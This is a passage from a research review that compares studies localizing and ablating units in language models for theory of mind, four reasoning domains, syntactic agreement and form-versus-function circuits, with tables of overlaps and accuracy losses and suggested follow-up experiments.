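The choice of control units also affects the result. Ablating the control units lowered performance by 0.07 to 0.12 for the three successful localizers and by 0.18 to 0.30 for the other five. A localizer can therefore fail this comparison because its control units are important. Using the same random units as controls for all eight localizers would remove that problem. Even compared with the intact model, ablating the ToM units from the broadest localizer lowered performance less than ablating those from the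 games or the false-belief stories.

Localizers that selected units reliably didn't always find units with a causal effect. In the tenfold cross-validation, the localizers for moral decisions and for everything pooled were among the most reproducible. Their units responded differently to new target and control stimuli in at least nine of ten rounds. But ablating those units did no more damage than ablating control units.

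The stricter, conjunctive selection rule brought no measurable benefit either. The researchers found no credible difference between its effects and those of the pooled rule, for either the false-belief localizer or the one based on lies and irony.

### What else the ToM units affect

Ablating the ToM units also hurt pragmatics performance more than ablating the controls did, by 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12). The researchers had predicted this would happen if the two abilities share units. However, the localizer based on lies and irony, which is the closest to the pragmatics benchmarks, didn't contribute to the effect. Ablating the units selected by its conjunctive version hurt pragmatics performance credibly less than ablating the control units did, a result the researchers call puzzling.

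To check that the units weren't simply necessary for language, the researchers used BLiMP, which tests grammar, and SNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The estimated loss on these was 0.13 (interval −0.10 to 0.35). They take this as support for their prediction that language would be spared, but the interval includes losses larger than the 0.25 on ToM. The direct test of whether the loss was larger on pragmatics than on language was also inconclusive, at 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41).

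The most effective localizer was also the only one that credibly damaged language, with a loss of 0.36 (0.06 to 0.64). In the printed pair, only the control question calls for an amount of money. Some of the selected units may therefore help produce a certain kind of next word, which could affect almost any task, but nobody has tested this.

The damage to entity tracking is harder to reconcile with a specific role in ToM, because the task is only to say what is in one of several boxes and involves no people or beliefs. Across the 13 models tested on it, performance fell more on entity tracking than on ToM or pragmatics with most of the localizers.

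The larger stimulus set supports a modest causal claim about the units selected by two kinds of localizer, but it doesn't show that those units serve ToM rather than other tasks. The results fit the description "units for following a situation" about as well as "ToM units". To test which description is better, a researcher could select units with an entity-tracking localizer, then compare how much they and the ToM-localizer units matter for ToM and entity-tracking tasks.

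### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues tested specificity much more thoroughly, using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they ablated the top 0.1% of neurons and measured the damage on every other task, which gave 2,070 combinations. They kept only problems that a model answered correctly in both versions, so a low starting score couldn't hide the damage.

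The neuron lists for two tasks in the same domain had a Jaccard overlap of 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the two lists are equally long, they share about 23% and 6% of their neurons, respectively. Ablating a task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

These averages weight formal reasoning heavily, because it has 20 of the 46 tasks and so about two thirds of the pairs within a domain (190 of 290). If each domain counted equally, the overlap within domains would be about 11.4% and the loss about 19.1 points. The table gives the results for each domain, with losses in percentage points.

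| Domain | Tasks | Overlap: same domain, other domains | Loss on its tasks: own neurons | Loss on its tasks: other domains' neurons | Loss on other domains' tasks from its neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2%, 3.1% | 32.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9%, 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7%, 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6%, 3.0% | 7.9 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

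Formal reasoning, language and physical reasoning clearly meet the condition for a double dissociation. Language neurons are especially specific, since they hardly affect the reasoning tasks, and reasoning neurons hardly affect language.

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, because the performance losses from ablating its own neurons and from ablating other domains' neurons didn't differ significantly. Social reasoning tasks shared significantly more neurons with one another than with other tasks (p = 0.017), but this overlap doesn't show that social reasoning depends on those neurons.

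Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. The model reasoned correctly but made grammatical mistakes when they set its language neurons to zero. When they instead zeroed its physical reasoning neurons, its sentences were grammatical but its conclusions were wrong. This is one question in one model, and the researchers ablated the top 5% of neurons instead of 0.1% to make the effects visible.

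### Could shared prompt templates explain the overlap?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar prompts. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template, so 21 of the 36 task pairs in that domain share it. The template asks for the physical outcome, shows two examples with their answers, then gives a third case. Three of the nine social tasks also show two examples first, and another three come from the same earlier benchmark and ask what the model thinks about people such as Ali and Wei.

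Attribution patching removes the simplest effect of a template, because both versions of a problem contain the same template text. A neuron that responds only to that text is equally active in both and gets a score of zero.

But a template can also determine how the model finds the answer. In the printed physical example, light shines on peat moss, which absorbs it, and on a window, which reflects it. The model must then choose between "absorbs" and "reflects" for a piece of charcoal. It could do this by judging whether charcoal is more like peat or glass and repeating the matching label. Neurons that compare a new case with earlier examples would help in all seven tasks, even though they aren't specific to physics.

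Such neurons should also be useful in the three social tasks that begin with examples. That might help explain why physical reasoning overlaps most with other domains and loses the most accuracy when those domains' neurons are ablated. Han and colleagues could check this with their existing results. If the template matters, the seven physical tasks should overlap more with those three social tasks than with the other six social tasks.

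As a check, they ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly in 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, where chance is 25%. In the reasoning pairs, it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Its neurons overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as across them, but this ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks.

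This makes it unlikely that the prompts alone produce the four domains in any network. It doesn't rule out an effect of templates in the larger models, because a model that doesn't distinguish two cases can't be comparing them with the examples. The baseline is also coarse, since the top 0.1% is only about 37 neurons in GPT-2 small, compared with 1,311 to 2,523 in the larger models.

Han and colleagues also measured how similar the prompts were in wording and in meaning. They grouped the tasks by each measure and compared the groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. They then tested whether being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after accounting for prompt similarity.

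| Tasks grouped by | Match with the four domains | Remaining effect of domain on neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | – |
| Shared words (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Average word meaning (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Sentence meaning (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's input values for each token | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Neuron overlap matches the domains much better than any measure of the prompts, and the effect of domain stays significant in every case (p < 0.001), but it is much smaller (0.14) after controlling for sentence meaning. Some of that reduction may be misleading, because problems that need the same kind of reasoning tend to have similar meanings. None of the four measures directly describes prompt layout or the use of examples, so the question about templates remains open.

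The most direct test would put every task into several templates and use the same templates in all four domains. A researcher could then select neurons with one template and ablate them while the model answers prompts written in another.

### Different kinds of grammar

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* provides the clearest evidence that a narrow localizer can select narrow units. The researchers used the same seven models, selection rule and number of sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, so only the sentences changed. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67, and the most widely shared unit, in Gemma-3-4B, was in the top 1% for 52.

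Units overlapped most for different kinds of agreement. The table shows the average share of units that two phenomena had in common.

| Kind of agreement | Example of the rule | Same kind | Other kinds of agreement | Other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | "this hat", "these hats" | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Subject and verb | "the actress stands", "the actresses stand" | 40% | 23% | 7% |
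| Pronoun and the person it refers to | "Katherine … herself" | 23% | 15% | 6% |

If a researcher selected units using only determiners and nouns, the label "grammar units" would therefore be wrong for most of grammar. "Agreement units" has more support, but two different kinds of agreement share less than a quarter of their units.

Some of the figures for a single kind of agreement are weak evidence of breadth. The benchmark contains eight variants of determiner–noun agreement, such as versions with an adjective or an irregular noun, so the 69% partly measures overlap between very similar sentences. The 23% for pronouns comes from a single pair of phenomena. Within other traditional categories, phenomena shared very few units. Two phenomena involving quantifiers, for example, shared about 2% of their units, slightly less than they shared with phenomena in other categories.

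The researchers also checked whether agreement units respond to unusual words rather than grammar. They replaced nouns or verbs in sentences with words of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The units selected with these sentences overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. The researchers point out that this is somewhat lower than the 15% to 23% overlap between different kinds of agreement. But it is higher than the 6% to 8% overlap between agreement and other grammar, so some agreement units may respond to unexpected words of any kind.

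Ablating the top 1% of units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on new sentences of the same kind by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B to 0.8 in DeepSeek-7B. The gap between selected and random units was smaller under two other ablation settings. Ablating 5% of units lowered accuracy by 15.2 points for selected units and 12.7 for random ones. Ablating 1% by setting units to an average value instead of zero lowered it by 7.9 and 5.8 points.

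These ablations show that the selected units matter for the phenomenon they were selected for. The researchers didn't ablate the units for one phenomenon and test another, so the only evidence that different kinds of agreement depend on the same units is the overlap between the sets of selected units.

Five of the eight language tasks in the study by Han and colleagues test agreement, and three of those five are variants of determiner–noun agreement. Given the results above, the study's "language neurons" may represent agreement better than they represent language in general.

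### When overlap and function disagree

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared five tasks about the form of language with five that use language for something else, such as reasoning or recalling facts. They identified a circuit for each task in five models.

The researchers compared the circuits in two ways, starting with how much they overlapped. Circuits for tasks about the form of language overlapped little with those for other tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another, so the researchers found no single circuit for form.

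The second comparison was cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task can perform another. For example, the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The researchers keep the normal activity inside a circuit and replace the rest with activity from "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the model still chooses "are", the circuit contains enough of the mechanism to do the task. In the cross-task version, they test a circuit they identified using a different task.

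By this measure, the two groups of tasks did separate. Circuits for form tasks performed better on other form tasks than on functional tasks, and circuits for functional tasks performed better on other functional tasks. The circuits may share a small number of important connections, or different connections may carry similar information.

The faithfulness test keeps only the circuit, so it also shows whether the circuit is enough for the task. Ablation can't show this because it only tests whether the removed units are necessary. None of the ToM localizer studies described here tested whether the selected units were enough to answer the questions.

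### How the studies compare

| Study | Stimuli | Breadth | Selection rule | Intervention | Specificity test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, ToM | 20 stories | One kind of belief story | Top 1% of block outputs by t | Zeroing | False against true beliefs | Apparently specialized units in 4 of 10 models |
| Jamaa and colleagues | The same 20 stories and 200 sums | One form of each capability | Top 1% of block outputs by t | Zeroing | ToM against arithmetic units on ToM | No significantly larger loss than with random units |
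| *On Emergent Social World Models* | 1,400 stories and questions | Six kinds of ToM story | Significant t-values, at most 1% of block outputs | Zeroing | Language, entity tracking and analogies | Small average effect, mainly from games and false beliefs; entity tracking also suffers |
| Han and colleagues | About 49,000 pairs of problems before filtering | 46 tasks in four domains | Top 0.1% of neurons by attribution patching | Activity from the other version of the problem | Every task's neurons on every other task | Clear separation, except for social reasoning |
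| *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* | 67,000 pairs of sentences | 67 grammatical phenomena | Top 1% of block outputs by t, using absolute activity | Zeroing | Overlap only | Shared units for agreement, few for grammar in general |
| Hanna and colleagues | Ten tasks | Five tasks about form, five functional | Circuits | Replacing activity outside the circuit | One task's circuit on another task | Little overlap, but separate functions |

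The table omits the topographic model in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* because the study's results cover only how units respond. As Han and colleagues point out, the study found units that respond to several kinds of reasoning but did not test whether those groups of units overlap or whether the model depends on them.

Studies with broader stimulus sets generally report better results, but they also changed the models and other parts of the method, so none of them shows how much of the improvement came from the broader sets.

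Size and breadth also increased together. A researcher could separate them using the sentence pairs from the grammar study. One list of units would be selected with 1,000 pairs from a single phenomenon, and another with 1,000 pairs drawn evenly from 50 phenomena, using the same method otherwise. Ablating each list and testing the model on phenomena in neither set would show whether breadth alone selects units that matter for grammar more generally.
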